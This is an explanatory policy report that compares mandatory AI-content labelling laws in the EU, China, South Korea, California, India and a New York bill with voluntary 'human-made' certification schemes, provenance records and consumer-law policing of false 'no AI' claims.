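# Mandatory AI labels versus policed "human-made" claims

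## Two ways to tell people what is made with AI

Governments can help people know which books, pictures, videos and articles come from generative AI in two broad ways. A labelling mandate is a law that requires a notice, such as "AI-generated", on everything in its scope. A claims-only regime requires no notice, and the state acts only when someone falsely or misleadingly claims that something is human-made. A mandate therefore makes people who use AI disclose it, whereas a claims-only regime leaves people who don't use AI to say so if they want buyers to know.

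A self-published fantasy novel sold online might combine text written entirely by its author, interior illustrations produced by an AI image generator, and a cover painted by a human artist.

A New York bill comes close to a pure mandate for such a book. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) would make publishers disclose conspicuously on the cover that a book was "wholly or partially" created with generative AI, and it covers pictures as well as text. It is not law; FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page *S 1815* (2025) shows one Senate committee passing it to another on 1 April 2026. Under the bill, the writer would have to put a notice on her cover, where a buyer would see it before paying. The buyer would not learn that the words are hers, because the bill requires only disclosure of AI use. Labels can include more detail, as MyBibliotheca's *Disclosing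 AI on ARC and The Commons* (2026) shows. On that small book site, authors tick what they used AI for (cover art, story content, translation and so on), and readers see an "AI disclosed" badge that opens into the list. The European Union's AI Act is narrower than the New York bill. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, suppliers of image generators must mark their output so that software can recognise it, but visible labels are required only for deepfakes and some text on public matters, so pictures of dragons probably need none.

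Under a claims-only regime, the writer doesn't have to disclose the AI pictures, so the buyer sees an ordinary listing. She may also truthfully advertise her prose as human-written, but if she called the whole book "made without AI", she would be making a false claim and could face a penalty. She might prefer a mark backed by an organisation, such as the "Human Authored" mark licensed by the Authors Guild, an American writers' association. The Guild's *Human Authored Usage Guidelines* allow the mark on covers and in shop listings. According to its *Human Authored FAQ*, the mark certifies only the text and allows minor AI use such as spell-checking. The Guild rules out AI-generated cover art as against the spirit of the programme, but this book's cover is a painting. By the letter of those rules, the novel could carry the "Human Authored" mark even though it is full of AI pictures.

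Amazon, today's largest bookshop, has a policy that falls between mandatory AI labels and policed "human-made" claims. Amazon KDP's *Content Guidelines*, which govern self-published books there, require authors to tell Amazon about AI-generated text and images, including interior artwork. The guidelines don't require authors to tell readers.

Makers can also be mistaken about whether their own work used AI. Entangled Text's *Tor pulls Ilona Andrews cover after finding generative AI* (2026) reports that the publisher Tor withdrew the cover of a novel by Ilona Andrews in November 2026 after confirming that the art used generative AI, which both the author's contract and the art contract banned. A "no AI" sticker on that book would have been false even if the author had believed it was true.

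### What a buyer cannot check

A presence label is a notice that a product has an attribute ("AI-generated", "contains GMO"). An absence claim is a statement that it lacks one ("human-made", "no AI", "non-GMO"). Both matter most for what economists call credence attributes, which buyers cannot check even after using the product. A shopper can taste whether a tomato is sweet, but not whether the farmer followed organic rules.

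For most readers, AI authorship is a credence attribute, a quality they cannot verify even after reading the text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) gathers the evidence. Across six experiments with 4,600 participants, people judging whether self-descriptions were AI-written were right 50–52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. In separate work, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. However, people who use language models for writing every day identify AI-generated non-fiction with high accuracy.

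When works aren't labeled, people still guess whether AI made them. Dibia examined 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and found that reviewers suspected AI authorship in 4.4% of them, and in 35.1% of those for books about generative AI. Some reviewers cited evidence, such as an author who doesn't seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow writing. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) finds that people who love a piece of AI-generated art tend to think a human made it. So these guesses partly depend on whether people liked the work.

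### Four groups of items

Once labels and claims exist, a buyer meets four kinds of item, and the two designs fill them differently.

| Group | Under a labelling mandate | Under a claims-only regime |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled AI items | Everything in scope, if makers comply | Only what makers choose to label |
| Unlabelled AI items | Items that break the rule or fall outside it | Most AI items, lawfully |
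| Unlabelled human items | Most human work | Human work whose makers claim nothing |
| Items claimed to be human-made | An optional extra; some claims may be false | The main signal; some claims may be false |

How much a buyer can conclude depends on two error rates. The missed-label rate is the share of AI items covered by a mandate that reach people without the required label. The false-claim rate is the share of AI items that someone claims are human-made.

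*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used AI-detection software on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels sold on Amazon. The software flagged some AI text in about 37% of them, and none of the books disclosed whether they contained any. Two invented error rates show how missed labels would affect buyers under a mandate covering 1,000 such books, 371 with AI text and 629 without. If 10% of the AI books went unlabelled, 37 of the 666 unlabelled books would contain AI text, and a buyer who read "no label" as "human" would be wrong about 6% of the time. If 50% went unlabelled, the buyer would be wrong about 23% of the time.

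Without the mandate, if 5% of AI books falsely claimed to be human-made, there would be about 19 such books. If every human author also made the claim, only 3% of the claims would be false. If only one human author in ten made it, there would be 63 honest claims, and 23% of all claims would be false. Buyers would also learn almost nothing about the 900 or so books that carry no claim. A claims-only system can therefore fail with very little cheating, because too few honest makers use the label.

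A government can use both designs. Ordinary consumer law in the US and the EU already forbids false statements about products, so in practice a mandate adds to some existing policing of claims. The Authors Guild wants both. It has lobbied since 2023 for laws requiring disclosure of AI-generated content, and in the meantime it offers its mark to writers who want to distinguish their work. A third option is to label all online content, whether human or AI. The Center for Data Innovation's *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short* (2024), a think-tank report, argues for doing this voluntarily, through shared technical standards for recording where a file came from, and against mandates.

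### Why compare with food

Food sellers and regulators have faced these choices for decades. Genetically modified food has had both designs, and Scott describes in *The Economics of Labeling Credence Goods* an American market where "non-GMO", organic and "bioengineered" labels compete for the same shoppers. US beef and pork moved from mandatory to voluntary origin labels, allowing a rare before-and-after comparison. Organic is the closest model for "human-made" because it is a voluntary claim backed by certification. Kuchler, Greene and colleagues found that national organic standards have produced credible labels that often confuse consumers.

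The analogy has limits, and the most practical one is copying. A dairy labels a carton of milk once, but strangers can easily crop, screenshot and repost a picture, and the label has to survive each time. New items are also easy to produce. In the sample that Chakrabarty and colleagues studied, the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold between early 2023 and early 2026, which is faster growth than farm inspectors have had to keep up with.

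AI use also comes in degrees. Food has thresholds and grades, but a single book can mix a spell-checked chapter, a machine-polished one and a generated one. Of the novels in the Amazon sample, 17% had AI text in up to a quarter of their length and 20% had more. Amazon counts text as AI-generated if an AI tool created the first version, even if the text was then substantially edited, but not if a person wrote it and an AI tool refined it. A plain label doesn't show these differences. *More Human or More AI?* (2026) reviews research finding that readers who see "AI-generated" on a news headline assume no human was involved. Readers who assumed this about the illustrated novel would be wrong about every sentence in it.

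The most fundamental difference between genetically modified food and AI-generated media is that the media can also mislead people about events. A shopper can be misled about what kind of corn is in a bag, while someone who sees a generated photograph of an explosion can be misled about both how the image was made and whether the explosion happened.

### What the labels are for

Supporters of labelling therefore want different things, and often several at once. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that 18 social media platforms had principles on disclosing or labelling AI content, with stated purposes ranging from safeguarding authenticity to protecting the rights of human creators.

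The usual justification for mandates is that they prevent deception about events, but a label about origin does this only indirectly. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, separate process labels, which explain how something was made, from harm labels, which warn that it may mislead. They showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI images. In the first of their two experiments, an "AI-Generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations and a "Manipulated" label by 0.27, both modest effects. The "AI-Generated" label had no detectable effect on people's stated willingness to share the post. Policing only "human-made" claims does even less to prevent such deception, because people tend to assume that an unlabeled image that looks like a photograph is one, so someone posting a fake photo of an explosion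 doesn't need to call it "human-made".

A separate aim is to let people act on a preference for human work, which doesn't require showing that AI work causes harm. Someone may want a novel written by a person for the same kind of reason that someone else wants free-range eggs. The Authors Guild appeals to this preference when it speaks of readers' "right to know" in Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Rolls Out Human Authored Certification Program* (2025). Either design could serve this aim if buyers can find the human work and believe the sign on it.

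The same statement argues from fair competition that writers should be able to distinguish their work in AI-saturated markets. *Organic Websites* (Torrance and Tomlinson, 2025) makes a similar argument and proposes organic-style certification for websites, with grades from fully human-written to fully AI-generated. Some evidence supports the worry. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared novels released in 2023 and 2025 and found that, among books with no detected AI text, revenue per selling title fell in seven of eight genres. The data are observational, but the losses were larger where AI text was more common.

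It is doubtful that labels can repair that. Golan, Kuchler and colleagues (2001), in *Economics of Food Labeling*, argue that mandatory labels work best where sellers know something buyers don't, and rarely fix spillovers, which are costs that fall on people outside the sale. A human novelist's lost income comes partly from each problem. A label can win back readers who would have chosen her book had they known the alternative was made with AI, but it won't change what readers buy if they don't mind who wrote their romance novels.

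### Informed trust

This report compares the two designs by how well they support informed trust. People have informed trust when their beliefs about an item's origin fit the evidence and the label doesn't unduly change their beliefs about whether its content is true or good. This standard doesn't simply reward whichever label frightens people most. The European Commission similarly says that chatbots must identify themselves so that people can "calibrate their trust in the content accordingly".

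A design should first leave people with correct beliefs about both labelled and unlabelled items. Labels can improve beliefs about one and worsen beliefs about the other. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI images, as intended. But participants also became more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images, and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images.

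That last result is an unearned penalty, and avoiding it is the next test. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) cites several experiments in which people rated the same text as less accurate when it carried an AI label, and replicates the effect. Part of this drop may be justified. If some kinds of AI text contain more errors, a reader who can't check the facts is right to trust them a little less, and only the drop beyond that is unearned. It is also reasonable to like a painting less after learning that no person painted it, if human effort was part of the appeal, but it is a mistake to disbelieve a true statement because one dislikes how it was produced.

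The remaining tests are resistance to cheating and burden. A system resists cheating if it keeps the rates of missed labels and false claims low even when lying is profitable, without falsely accusing many honest people. Burden covers how much work the system creates for makers, platforms and regulators, how much money it takes, and who bears each. A mandate burdens the illustrated novel's author because she used an image generator, while a claims-only regime burdens her only if she wants the mark for the sentences she wrote herself. The Authors Guild charges non-members $10 a title for its mark and expects that enforcing it could cost the Guild a six-figure sum.

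## What laws that mandate AI labels require

The New York bill would require a visible notice on any book that contains AI-generated text or pictures. Most labelling mandates already in force require less. The European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of AI generators to put machine-readable marks (watermarks or metadata that people usually can't see) into almost everything their systems produce, but it requires publishers to show a visible label on only a small part of it. China requires visible labels on far more content, and California lets users decide whether to add them.

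### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 places duties on providers, which supply an AI system under their own name (such as the maker of an image generator), and on deployers, which use such a system in their work (such as a newspaper or an advertising agency). For published content, Article 50(2) applies to providers and Article 50(4) to deployers.

Most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

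Under Article 50(2), providers must mark AI-generated or AI-altered text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them. As far as the technology allows, the marks should survive ordinary alterations and deliberate attacks, and detection should work across different companies' systems. Providers must also make a detector available, because a mark that nobody can read doesn't satisfy the rule. The Act requires that people get this information by their first exposure to the content, which the Commission interprets as the moment when someone wants to check. The hidden marks therefore mainly help people who already suspect that the content was made or altered with AI.

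A work can need a mark even if a human made most of it. However, Article 50(2) exempts standard editing and changes that do not alter the substance. The Commission treats spell-checking, translation, minor cropping and red-eye removal as exempt. An AI-generated summary of an article needs a mark, and so does a photograph if AI adds a person in a way that changes its meaning. The rule does not cover computer code or very short outputs, such as captions.

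Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act requires deployers to label deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and could be mistaken for authentic. The Commission reads "existing" broadly enough to cover a photorealistic woman who never lived, because she could have, but not a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower. The deployer's intentions are irrelevant if the content could mislead its foreseeable audience, including any children. People must be able to see or hear the label without special tools, so the generator's hidden mark isn't enough.

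Disclosure rules are lighter for deepfakes in artistic, satirical and fictional works. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 50* still requires deployers to disclose the deepfake, but in a way that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". A film with a digitally de-aged actor, for example, still needs a disclosure. The Commission applies this concession strictly, so a work that both informs and entertains needs the ordinary label. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) notes that all the Guidelines' advertising examples fall under the ordinary rule.

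Deployers must also label AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, health or science. This duty doesn't apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must examine the substance and check facts, not just correct the grammar. The exception lapses if an AI system makes substantive changes after the editor signs off.

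The maximum fine for breaking these rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone may complain to them.

### Which systems got extra time

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. An EU amending law of 8 July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, gave some providers until 2 December to comply. The European Commission says the extension covers only the marking and detection duty in Article 50(2), and only for systems that were on the market before 2 August. The Slovenian regulator AKOS also says in its summary, *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, that the other transparency duties were not deferred.

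The supplier of an image generator launched in September 2026 had to add hidden marks to its output from the first day. A company that used an older generator to make a deepfake that month had to label it visibly, even though the generator's supplier had three more months to add hidden marks.

Deployers don't have to label deepfakes that they generated before 2 August. For text on public matters, the date of publication counts, so an unreviewed article that a chatbot wrote in July needs a label if it is published on or after 2 August.

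### What the Code and the icons add

The Act sets goals for marks but does not specify a technique. The voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026, describes the method. Six independent experts drafted it. The Commission judged it adequate on 8 July, and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, did so the next day.

According to the law firm Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), the drafters concluded that no single marking technique meets all of the Act's requirements, so signatories must use at least two layers where necessary, such as metadata plus a watermark. Metadata can carry more detail than a watermark, but a screenshot removes it, while a watermark in the pixels may survive. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* reports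 that signatories also commit to making their marks as hard to remove as they can. Reed Smith lists 2 February 2027 as the deadline for a shared solution for detecting watermarks, so that detectors eventually work across companies.

For deployers, the Code covers where to place labels and how to use spoken disclaimers in audio-only content. It comes with an optional EU icon in three versions: a basic one, one for fully AI-generated content and one for content partly modified with AI. CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* reports that in user tests people recognised the basic icon better when a word such as "modified" appeared beside it. The separate icons could correct the common assumption that "AI-generated" means no human was involved, but deployers may use the basic icon, which doesn't distinguish between the two cases. Using any of the three icons doesn't prove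 compliance.

The main benefit of signing the Code is predictability. Regulators will concentrate on whether signatories follow it, and may count that in their favour when setting a fine. Companies that don't sign have to show that their own measures work, and the Commission expects them to compare those measures with the Code's.

The European Commission (2026) lists 266 organisations that had signed by 18 November 2026, up from about 190 at the end of July. The section for providers has 103 signatories and the section for deployers has 219, so 56 organisations signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The image generator Midjourney and the song generator Suno are not on the list, but the law binds them anyway. The deployers include many advertising agencies, a few large companies such as Lufthansa and Iberdrola, and a number of Greek and Lithuanian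 news sites.

Enforcement has barely had time to start. Deployers have had to label AI content for four months, and the extension for older generators ended on 2 December. The Commission's November update to the list of signatories adds new names but records no fines.

### China, South Korea, California and India

China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on 1 September 2025. They cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, and require both labels that people can perceive and metadata in the file. Services that generate content must add the labels, people who post AI content online must declare it, and platforms must check files for metadata and add their own notice. If a platform finds no metadata and the uploader declares nothing, but the content shows signs of AI generation, the platform must mark it as suspected AI content.

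The Chinese measures also forbid anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding a label, or from damaging other people's rights through improper labelling. Someone who puts an "AI-generated" label on a genuine photograph to discredit it could therefore break the rules. Article 50 has no equivalent. Such a ban matters for informed trust because a false AI label can make people doubt a real event.

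South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, applies to businesses that offer AI products and services. Someone who only uses an AI tool to make a video has no duty to label it. California's AI Transparency Act has applied to providers of large AI generators since 2 August 2026. They must embed hidden marks, offer a free detector and let users choose whether to add a visible label. From 2027, an amendment will also require large platforms to show people available provenance data. India's amended IT Rules, in force since 20 February 2026, resemble China's in requiring visible labels, metadata and user declarations, but they cover only realistic audio and visual content.

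| Law | Scope | Who must act | Form of label | Main exceptions | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 50(2) | Text, images, audio, video | Suppliers of generators | Machine-readable mark, plus a detector | Standard editing, minor changes, computer code | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU, 50(4) | Deepfakes; text informing the public on public matters | Professional users | Visible or audible | Text with human review and editorial responsibility; lighter duty for art | Same as 50(2) |
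| China | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes | Generators, platforms, people who post | Visible or audible, plus metadata | Generators may supply unlabelled files on request if the user accepts the duty to label | Set by other Chinese laws |
| South Korea | Output of generative AI, with a stricter rule for realistic fakes | Businesses offering AI products or services | Visible or machine-readable; clear notice for realistic fakes | Lighter duty for art | Up to 30 million won for failing to tell users about AI or defying a correction order |
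| California | Images, audio, video | Generators with over 1 million monthly users | Hidden mark and detector; visible label optional | Text; games, films and television without user-generated content | $5,000 per violation per day |
| India | Realistic audio and visual content | Platforms, including generators; users of large platforms must declare | Visible or audible, plus metadata where feasible | Text; good-faith editing; accessibility tools | Platforms can lose legal protection for users' posts |

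### Three items under EU and Chinese rules

If a newspaper uses AI only to extend a strip of sky so that a photograph of a politician at a rally fits the page, the EU requires no visible label, because the Commission treats filling in pixels to change an image's proportions as a minor alteration. If the AI fills empty seats with supporters, the picture is a deepfake and needs a label. For the many cases in between, the Commission warns only that substantial editing of the background in news pictures, beyond normal editorial practice, may change how people judge the pictures' authenticity. Editors can't avoid the label by approving the picture, since the exception for editorial review covers only text.

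In China, the fill tool would probably have to label the image in either case, because the rules cover services that can generate or significantly change content. The newspaper would also have to declare the AI content when posting the photo on a platform. The Chinese measures have no general exception for standard editing, so even the extra sky may need a label.

Suppose a chatbot drafts an article about a council's budget, and an editor checks the figures, corrects two of them and takes responsibility for publication. Under EU law, the publisher doesn't have to tell readers that AI wrote the draft. The chatbot's supplier must mark its output, but metadata is lost when a journalist copies the text into another document, and a watermark in the wording may not survive editing. China's measures have no exception for reviewed text, so a Chinese reader should see a label on an article that a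 European reader would take to be ordinary journalism.

Those two results reflect different ideas about what a label is for. The EU exception makes sense if the aim is to prevent false reports, because a responsible editor has checked the facts. But it does not help readers who want to know whether a person wrote the text.

The third item is a song with AI-generated music, words and voice. In the EU the generator must put a machine-readable mark in the audio. Whether listeners get a notice depends on how the song sounds. The Commission lists AI music that resembles an existing artist's individual style as a creative deepfake, so a record company releasing it would have to make the lighter disclosure. A realistic voice belonging to no one may also count as a deepfake, because the Commission includes people who could plausibly exist. An instrumental piece that imitates nobody probably needs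 no notice. In China the song would need a label wherever the music came from. The label could be, for example, a spoken notice, a rhythmic signal or a notice in the app that plays the song.

### What the EU mandate leaves unlabelled

The missed-label rate counts only content that a mandate covers, so a country could reduce it to zero and still have a lot of unlabelled AI content. For example, the Commission excludes AI-generated fantasy novels from the labelling duty for text. None of the roughly 5,300 Amazon novels in which Chakrabarty and colleagues detected AI text would need a visible label for that text under Article 50, but all of them would under the New York bill.

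The same is true of most advertising copy and product descriptions, cartoons, films with real actors in front of AI-generated scenery, and anything an editor has properly reviewed. These gaps follow from the law's purpose, since hardly anyone will mistake a cartoon for evidence of a real event.

The gap for private individuals is harder to defend. Article 50 doesn't require a visible label on a deepfake that someone makes in a personal capacity and posts on social media. A person can post a fake explosion for fun without labelling it, but a company has to label a synthetic presenter in a staff video. Platforms that only host the fake aren't deployers either. The Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks and help people detect AI content, but the AI Act doesn't require it. The EU's Digital Services Act separately requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of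 such content.

### The case for mandates, and an objection

In the European Commission's press release *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argued for labels on the grounds that "Europeans have a right to know whether what they see, hear or read" comes from AI, above all when it can shape public debate. She also said that transparency protects trust. The Commission gives a more practical purpose in its Guidelines, to reduce impersonation, deception, large-scale manipulation and fraud.

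Virkkunen's right to know is much broader than the law she was presenting. If people have a right to know whether AI made anything they read, then the reviewed article and the fantasy novel should carry labels too. Article 50 makes more sense as protection against deception, and a law with that purpose can reasonably focus on realistic fakes and unchecked public information.

Justyna Lisinska and Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation argued in 2024 that mandatory labels for all AI-generated content would fail. They objected that content is too varied for one rule, that people can tamper with labels, and that requirements differ between countries. Their main objection was that labels don't address the harms that worry lawmakers: disinformation, intellectual property violations and harmful deepfakes. A fraudster who clones a voice to steal money won't label it as fake. A label also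 doesn't help a musician whose style someone has copied, because the labelled imitation still competes with the original. Lisinska and Castro preferred laws aimed at each harm, along with public education and voluntary labels for all content.

The EU's design addresses part of this problem. It requires visible labels on only some content, and the generator adds hidden marks before a fraudster receives the file, so the marks don't depend on the fraudster's honesty. If a platform reads the mark, it can warn people without the uploader's help. EU lawmakers also use labels alongside other laws. Labeling an illegal deepfake doesn't make it legal, and the regulation that extended the deadline for marks also bans AI systems intended to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

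That ban also supports Lisinska and Castro's objection, since lawmakers evidently didn't think a label was an adequate remedy for such images. The objection also applies to anyone who removes the marks, posts on a platform that doesn't check for them, or uses a generator that ignores the law. Wittenberg and colleagues found that even a label that reaches its audience may lower belief in a misleading post only modestly.

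Voluntary labels for all content would do even less to stop a determined liar, who can decline to use them, but they would help honest makers. A news agency could attach a provenance record (signed data on how a file was captured, generated and edited) to a real photograph of an explosion. The record would give viewers positive evidence that the picture came from a camera, which a mandate that marks only AI content can't do.

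## How human-made claims are made, checked and regulated

When a news agency attaches a provenance record to a photograph, it offers evidence that no law requires. Writers, illustrators and musicians who want to show that their work is human-made can choose from a growing number of badges. PetaPixel's *The Race to Find a Universal ‘No AI’ Logo is On* (2026) reports that BBC News found at least eight initiatives offering them. A later article in The Verge, which also appears as Digitpatrox's *Really, you made this without AI?*, counted at least 12. A badge may rest on the maker's word alone, a signed declaration, an audit, or a technical record of how the file was made.

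### Free badges

HINOKODO's *Human Made* offers icons that anyone can download from the games site itch.io at a price they choose. Users must keep the icons off products containing AI-generated creative work, and the designer asks them to act "in good faith". Nobody asks for evidence or keeps a register, so nobody can count the works that carry the icons. The better-known Not by AI badge also relies on trust. Willison (2023) noted that its rules required articles to contain less than 10% AI output.

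Someone who puts a free "human-made" badge on AI work breaks the designer's conditions, but a designer who gives badges away is unlikely to look for violations. A buyer therefore learns about as much from the badge as from the seller's statement "I didn't use AI". Either is some evidence when it comes from an illustrator with a reputation to lose, but very little when it comes from an unknown seller.

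### Signed declarations

To use the Authors Guild's "Human Authored" mark, an author must verify her identity, register the title and sign a licence agreement promising that people wrote the text. If a book has several authors, each must sign. The Guild then issues a registration number, which anyone can look up in a public database.

The Authors Guild relies on staff monitoring and on reports from readers and other authors to catch misuse of its mark. It doesn't test the text because it knows of no truly reliable test. Anyone who uses the mark without a licence infringes a trademark, and an author who signs falsely also breaches the contract. The Guild's planned responses range from warning letters and takedown requests to lawsuits.

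Two other writers' organisations run programmes under the same name. The law firm Wiggin's *AI and Copyright* explains that in Britain, authors sign a declaration that they didn't produce the work with a generative model, though they may use one for "assistive purposes" such as research. A similar Canadian programme opened in November 2026. The Writers' Union of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions* call the author's statement a legal declaration, and the Union won't advise on whether a particular book qualifies.

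The registers are growing but small. Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books* reports that the American register had 5,000 titles by over 3,000 authors when the Guild opened it to non-members in March 2026. Dillon's *Human Authored* (2026) reports that more than 1,400 authors registered over 2,000 books in the British scheme's first six months. The two schemes together cover about 7,000 titles, roughly half the number of novels in the Amazon sample that Chakrabarty and colleagues analysed. A system that relies only on human-made claims needs most honest makers to make them, and books are still far from that level of participation.

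### Audits

Auditors look for evidence beyond the maker's promise, but they disagree about what evidence to use. Proudly Human, an Australian organisation, certifies books, music, illustrations, films and jewellery. For books, it requires an application, an identity check and a declaration that the authors have kept to its limits on AI use, then checks the text with AI-detection software (CathNews, 2026). According to The Next Web's *To prove the anti-AI Pope’s words were human, his camp used AI*, the authors declare that AI wrote neither the first draft nor any sentences, and Proudly Human averages the results of four or five detectors.

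Averaging detectors' results helps only if the detectors make different mistakes. If they all misread the same formal style as machine-written, averaging five is little better than using one. Books by People, which certifies publishers, rejected automated detectors. Its co-founder told Publishers Weekly (2025) that they were "too vulnerable to being deceived and making mistakes".

Most of the services The Verge's reporter examined ask makers to show sketches or drafts to a human auditor. This takes a lot of work, but Digitpatrox calls it the most reliable method available. At the other extreme, Verify My Writing awards a seal to any text that scores at least 95 out of 100 on the AI detector Pangram, according to *My Concerns About the Authors Guild Human Authored Certification* by the publishing commentator Jane Friedman.

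Proudly Human has announced few certifications. In April 2026 it announced its first certified podcast, having recently certified its first journalist and its first publisher (Proudly Human, 2026). Its chief executive, Trevor Woods, concedes that it can't prevent people from displaying its mark fraudulently. He promises to make the mark easy to verify and to take legal action against anyone who refuses to stop misusing it.

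Proudly Human's best-known certificate also shows how easily people could misread what an audit covers. In May 2026 the AI researcher Linch Zhang argued that parts of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI looked machine-written. Nobody proved this, and the Vatican never confirmed it. Proudly Human then certified *Maps of Hope*, a collection of the Pope's earlier speeches and writings. A reader who saw only that the Pope's words had been certified could think the certificate covered the encyclical.

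Proof I Did It, another verification service, records its results on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. This protects certificates from tampering but also makes mistaken ones hard to remove.

### Provenance records from cameras and software

The C2PA standard, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, replaces the maker's declaration with data from the tools. A camera that supports it writes a record of the capture into the photograph's file. It also calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the image data, and signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Editing software can add signed entries, including ones for AI edits. A viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signatures against a list of trusted certificates.

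Publishers can sign files too. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, keeps a list of publishers whose identity it has verified, including Deutsche Welle and Agence France-Presse. A signature from one of them confirms who published a picture and that nobody has altered it since. In the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Keeping it Human*, Nathan Freitas of the software project Proofmode says the video platform Divine makes stricter use of these records, checking that a clip comes from a real device running trusted software.

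Even a valid record cannot always show that a person made the work. Someone can photograph an AI-generated picture on a screen, and the camera will correctly record that it took a photograph. Text is harder to verify, because a signature can show who published an article but not who wrote it. One developer, commenting under Friedman's article, proposes recording the writing process instead, from start to finish.

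When a signing system fails, the remedy is to withdraw trust from its certificates, as Nikon did in 2025 after a photographer showed that one of its cameras could sign an image it hadn't captured. No register counts the files that carry C2PA records, and many files lose them when platforms strip metadata. The Verge's article calls the standard "wholly ineffectual" so far, mainly because people who profit from AI content have reasons to hide its origin. That criticism applies more to labelling AI than to authenticating real pictures, because news photographers want the record to survive.

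### The law on false claims

General consumer and trademark law already gives several parties a way to act against a false "no AI" claim, so governments don't need an AI statute to punish one.

| Legal route | Who can act | What they must show | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A claim likely to mislead reasonable buyers about something that matters to them | An order to stop; fines for breaking the order |
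| US law on false advertising between businesses | A competitor | A false or misleading advertising claim that harmed its sales or reputation | A court order, damages |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | National authorities and courts | A misleading claim likely to change an average buyer's decision | National penalties |
| UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | The Competition and Markets Authority, among others | Much the same as in the EU | Fines of up to £300,000 or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
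| Certification-mark law | The owner of the mark | Use without a licence, or on work that doesn't meet the standard | A court order, damages |

Suppose the illustrated fantasy novel's author prints "made without AI" on the cover, and the FTC investigates. The FTC first has to establish what those words mean to a reasonable buyer, which is easy here because the claim is explicit and covers the whole book.

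A case based on the "Human Authored" mark alone would be harder. The Guild limits the mark to text, but a buyer who sees it on a book full of pictures may assume that a person made those too. The FTC can treat an implied claim as deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable buyers, though it would probably want a survey to prove that. An author could therefore follow the Guild's rules and still make a legally deceptive claim.

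The FTC can then challenge the claim in two ways. It can prove that the claim is false, perhaps from the author's account with an image generator or from a hidden mark in the picture files. The EU's marking duty could thus help regulators police "no AI" claims. Alternatively, the FTC can show that she had no reasonable basis for the claim when she made it. US law requires advertisers to have their evidence before they advertise, a duty known as prior substantiation.

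For text, substantiation is the more useful approach, because the FTC could ask the author what evidence she relied on and wouldn't have to prove that AI wrote anything. She might produce drafts, notes and a file history, while a publisher might produce contracts in which its authors and artists promised not to use AI. The law sets no fixed amount of evidence, so the FTC weighs, among other things, the harm from a false claim, the cost of getting evidence and what experts in the field consider reasonable. A novelist who threw away her drafts wouldn't automatically lose, because her own account of how she worked is also evidence.

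A detector score would be weaker support for a human-made claim. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its AI detector as 98% accurate. The agency said the detector was 53% accurate on general text in testing, and barred Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence.

The FTC must also show that the claim is material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or do. It presumes this for explicit claims, so it wouldn't have to start by proving that readers prefer human-made books. It also wouldn't have to prove that the author intended to deceive. If Tor had put a "no AI" sticker on the Ilona Andrews cover, its contract with the artist would have helped show that it had a reasonable basis for the claim, but the sticker would still have been false.

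The weak point of the American system is the penalty. For a first offence under its general powers, the FTC usually gets an order to stop, and can seek fines if the seller breaks it. A separate rule for "Made in USA" labels allows fines from the first violation. A government that relied on policing "human-made" claims would want a similar rule, since a seller of cheap generated books could otherwise make false claims without risking a fine until the first order arrived.

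European law prohibits displaying a trust mark without authorisation, whatever the effect on buyers, so an authority could act quickly against someone who copied the "Human Authored" seal. It is harder to prove a case against an author who lied to get a licence, because she has authorisation. The authority would have to show that her claim misleads buyers, but it can demand evidence from her and treat the claim as inaccurate if she provides none.

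US trademark law also puts duties on the scheme. The owner of a certification mark must control how others use it, can't put it on its own products and can't refuse it to anyone whose work meets the standard. An owner that breaks these rules can lose the registration. The Authors Guild calls its mark registered in its FAQ, although it described the application as pending shortly before it opened the programme to non-members.

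Most of this law applies only to businesses. A person who posts a generated picture of an explosion, adds "no AI, I took this myself" and sells nothing will usually fall outside it. Article 50's visible-label duty has much the same gap.

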